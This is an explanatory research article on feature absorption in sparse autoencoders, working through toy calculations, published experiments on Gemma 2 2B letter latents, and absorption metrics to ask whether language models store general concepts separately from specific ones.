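# Do language models store general concepts separately from specific ones, or is feature absorption an artifact of the dictionary?

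## Absorption, and three ways a model could hold a general concept

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal states into parts a person can name. It affects general concepts. For example, one part of the autoencoder may seem to stand for "starts with S" and respond to almost every word that begins with S, but fail to respond to a few, such as "short", though nothing about those words explains why. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault in *A is for Absorption* and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

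When a general feature fails to fire where we would expect it to, the failure could be only a defect of the dictionary. It could also hide something the model uses, or the model may never have had the general concept. Which is right depends on how language models hold general concepts, which researchers have not settled.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). This list is the activation. Later layers work largely by taking weighted sums of it, so a natural guess is that the model records each property of the input as a direction in the space of such lists and adds in some of that direction when the property is present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the guess, which researchers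 call the linear representation hypothesis, as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the activation for an input x, each a is a direction, and each z(x) is the strength of one feature, a property of the input that the model represents. For any single input, nearly all the strengths are zero. This sparsity allows the number of features, M, to be much larger than the number of dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, but they rarely interfere because few are active at once. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. One direction per feature is a working assumption, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions.

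Because of superposition, nobody can read the features off the individual numbers in an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, tries to recover the sum from examples of activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation a into strengths h for a large set of units, the latents:

h = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per latent, in proportion to its strength:

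â = W_dec h + b_dec

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the total strength of all active latents. A common variant drops this penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents. The objective does not account for what the model does next with the activation, and this omission causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

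Researchers use two simpler tools as checks. A linear probe is a classifier, fitted to activations with known labels, that compares one weighted sum of the activation with a threshold. In an ablation, researchers set one latent's strength to zero and measure how the model's output changes. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations. Chanin and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the model uses it, so they pair their probes with ablations.

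### Parents, children and silent latents

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy by implication, so feature 1 is the parent of feature 2 if feature 1 is present whenever feature 2 is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word 'short'", and "is an animal" is a parent of "is a dog". This definition concerns features. For one latent to be the child of another, it must fire only when the other does, but that isn't sufficient. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports an apparent child that fired only on inputs where the supposed parent latent was barely active, and those inputs had no meaningful connection to the parent's concept.

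When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad latent is often replaced by several narrower ones. This is called feature splitting. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", instead of one for the letter. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the narrow latents as sets that together cover about the same inputs as the broad latent and hardly overlap. Anyone who has labelled the narrow latents can therefore recover the broad one by taking their union, and the split does not make the labels less accurate.

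A dictionary may still lose a general concept when its latent splits into more specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent for punctuation is left, though punctuation may be the category that matters to the model's behaviour.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the parent latent stays in the dictionary and looks intact. It fails to fire on certain children, and on those inputs the child's latent supplies the parent's direction as well as its own. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for dictionaries, illustrates this with a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of S-words and misses an arbitrary 5%. A user can't predict the misses from the latent's label. In small artificial data sets, *Toy models of feature absorption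 in SAEs* shows that parent latents sometimes fire weakly instead of not firing at all. It also shows that absorption can occur even when the parent and child features do not always appear together, if the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

In this account, "child" is a label that people applied. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the tokens on which 7,067 absorbing latents fire, in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with the tokens on which their parent latents fire. None of the absorbing latents fired only on tokens where its parent fired, and about half of their tokens did not start with the relevant letter. One latent that absorbed many S-words responds to the letters "st" anywhere, including in "estanding". On this evidence, absorption often happens between two concepts that overlap, and the gap in the parent's firing exists only relative to a list of S-words that a person drew up. The model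 may have no concept that matches the list.

### Separate storage, bundled storage, or a summary

Suppose first that the model has separate storage for the parent (possibility A). Every child's activation contains the same parent vector plus a refinement of its own. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use this form in a mathematical model of word families, with child i written as

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

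where v is the shared parent vector, rᵢ is the child's own part and α sets its size. They also place each rᵢ at right angles to v, a simplification related to a stronger claim about real models, hierarchical orthogonality. The formula alone does not amount to separate storage, though. The model must also read v, or vary it, independently of the rest. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* builds a similar demand into the word "feature", which there means a linear direction "with a specific function in the model".

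If models store general concepts separately from specific ones, absorption hides a real unit. A researcher who lists the active latents for "short" will find no entry for a variable the model is using, and a diagram of the computation will lack a node. Chanin and colleagues worry about latents that are supposed to track bias or deceptive behaviour. This worry is most serious under separate storage, because the model acts on the general signal while the latent named for it is inactive.

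Under bundled storage (possibility B), the directions for dog, cat and horse overlap, perhaps because the model treats the animals similarly. An observer can extract the overlap and call it "animal", but the model never uses it as a unit. Instead, it stores general information about animals separately for dogs, cats and horses. Absorption then mainly makes the label "animal" inaccurate, because the latent with that name covers only some animals. This will still mislead anyone who relies on the latent as a detector, but the child latents, which carry the general and specific information together, are arguably closer to how the model works.

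The last possibility (C) is that the general direction is only a summary, which the observer made by averaging some vectors. Any set of vectors has an average, and it can look more meaningful than it is. Suppose n child concepts have vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, so that they share no component. Their average still has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each of them (cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). For four children that is 0.5, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of a shared component. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports that random data can yield results similar to those that others had taken as signs of hierarchy. If the parent direction is only a summary, then the dictionary created the parent latent as a way to cover many inputs with a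 single latent, and its description of the model loses nothing when that latent fails to fire.

The answer could differ between concepts. A model could store spelling one way and animals another, and some of its later computations could use the general concept while others use only the specific ones.

### Why one layer cannot settle it

Separate and bundled storage can produce identical activations. Suppose the activation is v + d for "dog" and v + c for "cat", where v, d and c are orthogonal unit vectors. Two models could match up to this layer and differ after it.

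In the model with separate storage, one later unit detects animals by measuring the activation along v. It fires above 0.5, which both words exceed. Other units measure the activation along d and along c, with the same threshold, and tell the animals apart. The model with bundled storage has no animal detector. Its dog unit measures the activation along v + d and fires above 1.5. The word "dog" scores 2 and "cat" scores 1, so this model separates the two words just as well. Both models have the same activations at the layer in question, so a dictionary trained on those activations will also be the same.

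Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes the general argument that a dictionary may find one description of the activations while the model uses another. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the statistics of a layer, from features of the model, which its own computations use. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn the four combinations, because then one latent fires per object instead of two. A different sparsity penalty probably won't help, since the combinations remain the sparser description. In larger spaces the separate properties can be the sparser choice, and a well-tuned SAE will find them, but the model could then be using the combinations.

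Peng and colleagues predict that a parent lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models (models that output a vector for a text), and looked for parents and children in hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. At every level of the hierarchies, recovery was best in one of the two largest SAEs, and in some cases a parent faded and then returned. This makes it harder to dismiss the general direction as an accident of one small dictionary. But this result, too, only shows which directions describe the activations efficiently, and both imaginary models above would produce it.

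### Three tests

The easiest way to tell the possibilities apart is to fit a probe for "animal" on dogs, cats and horses, then try it on an unseen child, such as an axolotl. The new child matters because a linear classifier in d dimensions can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position, so with thousands of dimensions it can memorise a word list. If the children share nothing, their average has a cosine similarity of zero with a new one and the probe fails. Success therefore counts against the summary-only view, provided that the probe isn't detecting some other property that the animals share.

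A successful probe does not distinguish A from B, because the axolotl's activation contains v in both cases. It also does not show that the model can access what the probe found. Stanford AI Lab quotes a similar concern, from the 2023 work that first applied SAEs to this problem, that older dictionary methods might be "too strong" and recover features "which the model itself cannot access".

A more demanding test is to change the parent without changing which child is represented. In the imaginary model with separate storage, subtracting v from the activation for "dog" stops the animal detector from firing, but the dog unit still fires because the activation still scores 1 along d. In the model with bundled storage, the same subtraction lowers the dog unit's score from 2 to 1, below its threshold, so the model loses both "dog" and "animal". An intervention that removes "animal" and preserves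 "dog" is therefore much stronger evidence of separate storage than one that merely pushes the output towards "animal".

In Pythia-160m, a small research model, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that adding a family's shared direction raised the score of the parent word, and reversing it lowered the score. But adding a child's direction had the same median effect, so they claim a causal role only for the family's directions taken together. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also reports that interventions steer the predictions of language models, but this leaves open whether the parent concept changed while the child did not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that intervening along a chosen set of directions can mislead researchers about what the model normally uses, even when the intervention has exactly the intended effect on the output.

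The most direct test is to find later computation that reads the parent direction v. This means examining the weights of later layers, or several layers at once, as Apollo Research recommends, and not only the activations. A true reader responds to v equally strongly whichever child accompanies it, and does not respond to the refinements. Overlap with v is not enough to identify one, because in the bundled model every child detector has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with v and none reads the parent. One convincing reader would establish separate storage for that concept, but a failed search would prove much less, because a large model has many places to look.

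## How a sparsity penalty produces absorption

Suppose the activations contain only one parent feature and one child feature, with no noise. Let p be the parent's direction and c the direction the child adds to it, where p and c are orthogonal unit vectors. The parent is present in 25% of inputs. The child is present in 5%, always with the parent. The activation is therefore p in 20% of inputs, p + c in 5%, and zero in the other 75%.

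Two dictionaries, each with two latents, rebuild these activations perfectly. The first has the directions p and c, and both latents fire on a child input. The second has the directions p and p + c, and only the latent for p + c fires on a child input, so this dictionary is the absorbed one.

The reconstruction error is zero for both, so it can't decide between them. The average number of active latents can:

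- {p, c}: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30
- {p, p + c}: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

An L1 penalty depends on the total strength of the active latents instead of their number. A dictionary could make all its strengths tiny by making its decoder directions very long, so SAEs usually keep those directions at length 1. The vector p + c has length √2, so a latent pointing that way has to fire at a strength of about 1.414. The average L1 penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.414, or about 0.271, for the absorbed dictionary, against 0.30 for the separate one. Both kinds of penalty therefore favor the absorbed dictionary, however small the penalty is.

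No dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly has a lower L1 penalty than the absorbed one. When several directions of length 1 are scaled and added to produce an activation, their strengths must total at least the activation's length. The absorbed dictionary reaches this minimum on every input because it has a latent pointing in the direction of each kind of activation.

Absorption can reduce the sparsity penalty only if the child has its own latent. A real dictionary has room for latents for only some words that start with S, and the parent latent fails to fire only on those words. This would explain why the exceptions look arbitrary in terms of spelling.

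### What the activations leave open

The same data could also have come from only two vectors, p and q, that never occur together, with q equal to p + c. More data can't distinguish this case from one with separate parent and refinement features, because both produce the same activations at the same frequencies.

An L1 penalty selects the absorbed description even when separate features generated the data. An absorbed latent is therefore not evidence that the model stores the general and specific concepts together, and finding a separate latent for each under another objective would not be evidence that the model stores them separately.

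Inputs that contained c without p would break the tie, because the second dictionary could only produce c by subtracting p from (p + c), and an SAE's strengths are never negative. Peng and colleagues prove a much more general result. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough. Then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activations exactly, and none does so with fewer active latents. An exact dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

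A strict hierarchy violates the condition, because the child never appears without the parent. In the example above, the absorbed dictionary therefore needs only one active latent to represent two true features. Peng and colleagues predict that lost parents return, based on a separate theorem for hierarchies that requires an appropriate sparsity setting. But their theorems assume a fixed limit on the number of active latents, not a penalty for each one. In the example, the two dictionaries tie under a limit of two, and the absorbed dictionary does better under a limit of one. A penalty for each active latent favours the absorbed dictionary even when more latents could be active.

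### From the calculation to a trained autoencoder

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on data with the same firing rates. They placed four features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space and gave the SAE four latents, enough to represent every feature perfectly. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent per feature, and its encoder and decoder matched the true directions.

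The researchers then changed only one thing, making feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0 while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latents for features 2 and 3 came out as before. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder acquired a negative component along feature 1, so the latent fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. Inspecting only its decoder direction would not reveal this problem. The latent for feature 1 still detected feature 1, but its decoder now added features 0 and 1 together.

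They also give a proof, which works by connecting the two dictionaries with a continuous path. A number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). In the notation used here, the weights are:

- parent's latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p
- child's latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

On a parent-only input the first latent fires at 1 and the second stays silent. On a child input the first fires at 1 − δ and the second at 1, and the decoder returns

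(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of δ. The average sparsity penalty is 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20, which falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Gradient descent can therefore move from separate latents to absorbed ones without the loss ever increasing along the way.

In the proof, the child's decoder direction grows longer as δ increases, which makes the reduction in the sparsity penalty look larger than it would be in an SAE with directions of length 1. With this corrected, the penalty for a child input is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls continuously from 2 to 1.414 as δ increases, so the conclusion holds. A more serious limit is that the proof covers only weights of this form. It shows that absorption lowers the penalty, but the evidence that an SAE with random initial weights learns absorption comes from the experiment.

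### Messier features

Real features do not always have a strength of 1. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent's latent could stay partly on while the child's latent fired. With parent and child both at 1.00, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. With the parent at 0.90, the parent's latent dropped to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was off. These figures fit a child latent that adds a fixed amount of the parent, about 0.78, whenever it fires. The parent's latent can make up a shortfall but can't remove an excess, which probably keeps the fixed amount towards the lower end of the parent's range. Partial absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, because with both features at 1.00 the latents' total strength is 1.49, well below the 2.00 that separate latents would need.

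Chanin and colleagues also relaxed the hierarchy so that the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and absorption became milder. On inputs with both features, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00, and the child's at 1.05. The child latent's decoder direction seems to have contained about a third as much of the parent feature as of the child feature, which causes a reconstruction error whenever the child occurs alone.

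Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on active latents did not prevent absorption either. The test used 12 features, including one nested pair, and limited the SAE to an average of two active latents per input. An average of 2.14 true features were active per input, slightly over the limit. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the average number of active latents drops to 1.90, which is within the limit. Because the limit was slightly too tight to represent every feature separately, this test can't settle whether a looser one would have preserved the parent.

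Absorption-like behaviour doesn't require a hierarchy. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to this work, describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four features. The features were independent and each occurred in 20% of inputs, so any pair occurred together in 4%. One of the spare latents nevertheless came to represent a pair, and the latents for the two single features stopped firing when both were present. Minimizing the L1 penalty explains this, because a latent that points directly at a common combination lowers the total activation strength. The same effect may also be why the absorbing latents that Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined in Gemma 2 2B often overlapped with the parent concept instead of falling inside it.

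Tying the weights forces each latent to use the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. This should prevent absorption, because absorption requires the parent's latent to subtract c in its encoder direction but not in its decoder direction. In the simple experiments, tied SAEs recovered the true features even with spare latents, but tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed problematic patterns.

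*Broken Latents* traces a likely cause to dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features, which is probably normal for a language model. A tied SAE with five latents, trained on 20 independent features, learned the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The researchers then made a weaker feature the parent of two of those five. The parent was too weak to get its own latent, and each child's latent took on part of the parent and a negative amount of the other child. In another run, they made the parent one of the strongest features and used superposition, with 20 features in 19 dimensions. The latents for the parent and its two children were again mixed.

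In the extreme case, an SAE has a single latent. Given a parent, two children and one unrelated feature, that latent combined the parent with both children and left out the unrelated feature. A preference for fewer active latents can hardly explain this when there is only one. The mixture gives a lower reconstruction error than the pure parent direction. Sparsity is therefore not the only reason a dictionary might misrepresent a parent, which matters for methods that rely on a small dictionary to find general concepts first.

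### When the children collapse into the parent

In all these cases the child keeps its own latent. The children can also lose their latents while the shared direction survives, as when apple, banana and pear collapse into a single "fruit" direction. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues analyse this outcome in *HiPACE* and call it absorption too. Chanin and colleagues originally used the word for cases where the "apple" latent takes over the "fruit" direction and the "fruit" latent fails to fire on apples.

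*HiPACE* uses the family formula given earlier, in which child i is v + αrᵢ, and adds the assumption that several children can be present at once. If k children are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors:

x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for each active latent. One option is a latent for every child. Reconstruction is then exact and the cost is λk. The other is a single latent for v, which fires at strength k. This costs λ for the latent, plus an error of α²k because all k refinements are missing. The single latent is at least as cheap when

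α²k + λ ≤ λk, or λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With three children and α = 0.5, α² is 0.25 and the boundary is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. The table gives the total loss for a three-child input at one penalty below this boundary and one above it.

| Dictionary's active latents | Error | Cost at λ = 0.3 | Cost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per child (v + αrᵢ) | 0 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Shared direction v only | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
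| v and one refinement | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| v and all three refinements | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

The boundary separates the first two rows. The third is a mixed strategy, and *HiPACE* shows that no mixed strategy beats both pure ones at the same penalty. The last row represents the parent and the refinements separately, and is not part of the paper's comparison. Its loss is always λ higher than the first row's, for the same reason that {p, c} did worse than {p, p + c}.

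Each latent in the first row contains the parent's direction, so the dictionary that *HiPACE* treats as free of absorption is fully absorbed in the original sense of the term. The boundary marks where a dictionary would lose its child latents, and it doesn't predict when a "starts with S" latent should fail to fire on "short". The appendix of *HiPACE* also makes this distinction.

Collapse also requires siblings that appear together. When only one child is present, using the shared direction adds α² + λ to the loss and using the child's latent adds only λ, so the child's latent gives the lower loss at any penalty. The assumption that siblings appear together may be reasonable for an activation that summarises a list of fruits, but it fits poorly with the activation at a single word.

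Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α². In all of them, the switch to the shared direction occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty, with a median error of 2.6%. This test mostly checked the algebra, because it compared the losses of the two strategies directly and involved no training. Trained SAEs are a harder test, and they switched within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for the refinements, so separate components can evidently survive training even when they have the higher loss.

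The evidence from a real language model is weaker. The researchers preregistered a prediction about 50 word families in Pythia-160m. Families with a lower predicted boundary should more often share a single strongest latent, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The correlation was instead +0.41, and they attribute much of this to the effect of family size on their measure.

They then developed a new measure that compares how well the decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its children. After fixing the procedure, they applied it to families they had not used. With family size controlled for, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. The pattern is real, but it doesn't necessarily support the boundary. Once family size is held constant, the predicted boundary depends mainly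 on α², the spread of the children around their shared direction. So the finding is roughly that tightly clustered families have decoder directions closer to the cluster's centre, and many ways of fitting a dictionary might produce that.

The interventions described earlier are similarly ambiguous. At layer 6, adding either the shared direction or a child's direction raised the parent word's lead in the model's scores by a median of 0.0523, while adding random directions had almost no effect. Since a child's vector contains v, the test can't show which part of it raised the lead. Removing the parent direction from the activation reduced the lead by only 0.0086, so although the model responds when these directions are added, this experiment gives little evidence that it normally depends on them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues say that a finer answer would require making the parent and child directions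 orthogonal.

### Whether training finds the cheapest dictionary

The calculations so far identify the best dictionary for an objective, but a trained SAE may never reach it, especially with hundreds of features instead of two or four. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using 256 features in 64 dimensions. The phase diagram maps which outcome occurs as the fraction of features in parent–child pairs, the sparsity penalty and the number of latents vary. The design comes from MAIS, a mathematical research agenda by Lionel Levine. MAIS also contains a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features is the absorbed one from the start of this section, with one latent for the parent and one for the normalised sum of parent and child.

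Plascencia counted a dictionary as recovered if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it lay very close to a weighted sum of two features. None of the 200 training runs, across ten settings, produced a recovered dictionary or a merge.

The SAEs instead reached what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. They rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, using latents that mostly did not correspond to any feature. For the typical feature, the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity between about 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. The SAEs also used 10 to 28 times the share of their latents that the true features would have required. The results barely changed when Plascencia doubled the training time at the most promising setting, or when Plascencia ran a more usual training procedure on all 165 settings, which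 added 3,300 runs. A third of those runs had too few latents to recover every feature, but the rest had enough and still failed to do so.

Nesting did not cause the poor recovery, since the best setting matched 4.6% of features with no nested pairs and 4.5% with every feature in a nested pair. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more, raising the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6% in one comparison. Plascencia points out a flaw in the design. Making a feature a child also makes it 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

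The absence of merges is also limited evidence, because the test detects only latents made of two features and almost nothing else. It would miss a latent that combined a parent and child with small amounts of many other features. It also does not measure whether a parent's latent fails to activate when its child features are present. Plascencia used the basic L1 design, without later improvements to SAE training, and tested only one random set of feature directions.

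These results limit what the small examples can establish. An SAE can reconstruct activations nearly perfectly without finding either the separate features or the absorbed ones, so the dictionary with the lowest loss may not be the one that training produces. But the SAEs in the diffuse phase had between 23% and 48% of their latents active at once. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionary where Chanin and colleagues found the "short" exception, about 59 of some 16,000 latents are active on average, or 0.4%. Dictionaries for language models can be far sparser than anything in Plascencia's experiment, and the pressure that produces absorption in the small examples may affect them much more.

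## What happens to the general feature inside a trained dictionary

Researchers chose the true features in the artificial data, but nobody has a list of the true features in a language model. Chanin and colleagues therefore picked a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. A language model receives each token as a single unit, without its letters, so it has to learn during training that "short" begins with S. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B accurately named the first letter of both short and long tokens.

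### The spelling task

The prompt contains a few solved cases, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The researchers worked with the activation at the word "dog", some tokens before the model answers. Later layers must carry the letter from there to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at "dog" can change the answer.

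They scored the answer with the model's logits, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. If g is the logit and y is the correct letter, the metric is

m = g(y) − (average of g over the other 25 letters)

This shows whether a change made the model less confident, even when its answer stays correct.

The researchers also trained linear probes to detect each letter from the same activations. They used 80% of the tokens for training and ran all their tests, including those of the SAEs, on the other 20%. For each letter, they then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. Usually one or two latents were far more similar than the rest, and a second method of choosing gave nearly identical results, so the poor scores that followed probably didn't come from choosing the wrong latents.

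The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of them matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision (how often a latent is right when it fires) with recall (how many of the true cases it fires on). The letter latents had high precision and low recall in very sparse dictionaries, and the reverse in less sparse ones. On average, the best balance came with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but a rare letter like Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

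Part of the gap is unsurprising, since a probe is trained on labels for a single task, while a latent's encoder is trained to help reconstruct the whole activation. Absorption can account for some of the missed words, but not for latents that fire on words with the wrong letter, which is the main problem in the less sparse dictionaries.

### The case of "short"

In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. On a prompt with a series of S-words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fired instead. The probe can classify "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the first-letter information is present.

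The decoder direction of 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, compared with about 0.6 for 6510. But 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 usually does on other S-words (6510 did not fire on "short"). A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its strength times this cosine similarity. If 6510 normally fires at a strength of 1, it contributes about 0.6, and 1085 contributes 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 on "short". The rebuilt activation for "short" therefore contains about as much of the S direction as the activation for any other S-word.

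The model also depends on latent 1085. When the researchers set it to zero, the metric fell by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Logits are logarithmic, so a fall of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical other letter by about 400.

The effect could still have come from something else in the "short" latent, so the researchers removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. Setting the latent to zero now took away everything it adds except the S component, and the effect disappeared. With a cosine similarity of 0.12, the S component is 12% as long as the latent's full contribution, and what remains without it is 99% as long. The small part along the probe direction was therefore responsible for the large effect, while nearly all of the latent was irrelevant to the spelling answer.

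So the dictionary's reconstruction still contains the general content, and that content affects the model's behaviour. But anyone who checks latent 6510 to see whether the model represents "short" as an S-word will wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

### Counting absorbed words

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate for each letter in four steps:

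1. Find the main latents for the letter. A second latent counts as a main latent if adding it to a classifier raises F1 by more than 0.03, and so on for a third. This prevents ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the spelling answer, using a fast approximation to ablation called integrated gradients.
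4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S-words, the main latent misses 80 of them, and on 50 of those a single other latent clearly takes over. The rate is 5%, and the other 30 misses have some other cause or don't meet the definition.

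The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they say a range of values would work about as well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the last one. They think the rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric ignores words on which several latents share the S direction and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention (the part of the model that moves information between tokens) has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect.

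*SAEBench* replaces the ablation with a calculation. Let A be the total contribution of the absorbing latents along the probe direction, and M the total contribution of the main latents. The score for a word is

A / (A + M)

For "short" the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0), or 1. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that a fractional score can also detect partial absorption. In the artificial example where the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and the child's latent supplied the other 0.78 of the parent, the score would be 0.78. The original metric would count this as no absorption.

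The newer score works at every layer and for any concept that has a good probe, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the content. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a version that allows up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe. Latent 1085 narrowly passes this threshold, but some absorbing latents would be excluded, since Chanin and colleagues found that their similarities are typically between 0.05 and 0.15.

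### How absorption varies

In Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. It showed no obvious pattern across layers and varied widely between letters. The researchers also found absorption in dictionaries they trained themselves on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of these dictionaries used an L1 penalty and others a fixed limit on the number of active latents, so the effect doesn't depend on one model or one way of enforcing sparsity.

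*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports *SAEBench* scores for another set of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, where lower is better. The scores were 36.3 at layer 10, 33.1 at layer 14, 26.3 at layer 18 and 24.4 at layer 22, each with a spread of about 20 points, so the decline across layers may not mean much. The scores at layers 18 and 22 do show that the gap persists beyond the point where the original metric stops working. But the newer metric doesn't check whether the S direction at the word itself still matters to the answer. By these layers the model has already copied the letter elsewhere, so that direction may be easy to detect but no longer matter.

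Frequent letters may be more prone to absorption than rare ones. *C²R* (2026) tested a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and found absorption rates below 0.1 for rare letters such as Q, J and X. Across all 26 letters, the rank correlation between frequency and absorption was 0.40 (p = 0.041), but an ordinary correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The dictionary was trained with a method designed to reduce absorption, so the pattern might differ in a standard one. A link would make sense, because a common letter has more words frequent enough to have their own latents.

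The effect of sparsity is more disputed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares dictionaries on three models, including the larger Gemma 2 9B, and reports less absorption when a dictionary uses few latents per input. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in that case. The newer paper's dictionaries were trained with several methods, so they can differ in much more than sparsity, which may explain part of the disagreement.

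Peng and colleagues studied a case closer to the original result. In their text-embedding dictionaries, "starts with A" was one of the parents that faded and then returned. But the largest dictionaries could also use up to 128 latents per input, while the smallest could use only 32. When the researchers raised the limit to 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the parent no longer faded. They suggest that splitting may mostly result from too tight a limit on active latents.

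This also helps explain why Chanin and colleagues saw more absorption in wider dictionaries, while Peng and colleagues recovered parents best in their widest ones. Extra width gives more words their own latent, which makes absorption possible, and a larger allowance reduces the pressure to absorb. This explanation is a guess, because the two groups studied different kinds of model. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the width or sparsity isn't enough to solve the problem. In their experiments, the letter latents also started firing on the wrong words when the allowance was larger.

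### What a user loses and keeps

The most direct effect is that the latent becomes a less reliable classifier. Someone who monitors latent 6510 will miss "short" without warning, and looking at the words on which it fires most strongly won't reveal the problem. Adding the "short" latent to the monitor fixes only that word. In the researchers' tests, once a classifier had the main latents for a letter, each further latent typically improved its F1 by less than 0.01. A complete detector might therefore need a long list of word-specific latents, and the user would have to know which ones to include.

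Absorption also complicates circuits, which are diagrams of the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. A circuit for spelling "short" would include latent 1085 and leave out 6510, because 6510 does not activate on that word and so has no effect. That circuit describes the dictionary's latents accurately, but a diagram covering many words would have one node for most S-words and a separate node for each exception. It would not show that all these nodes affect the answer through roughly the same direction.

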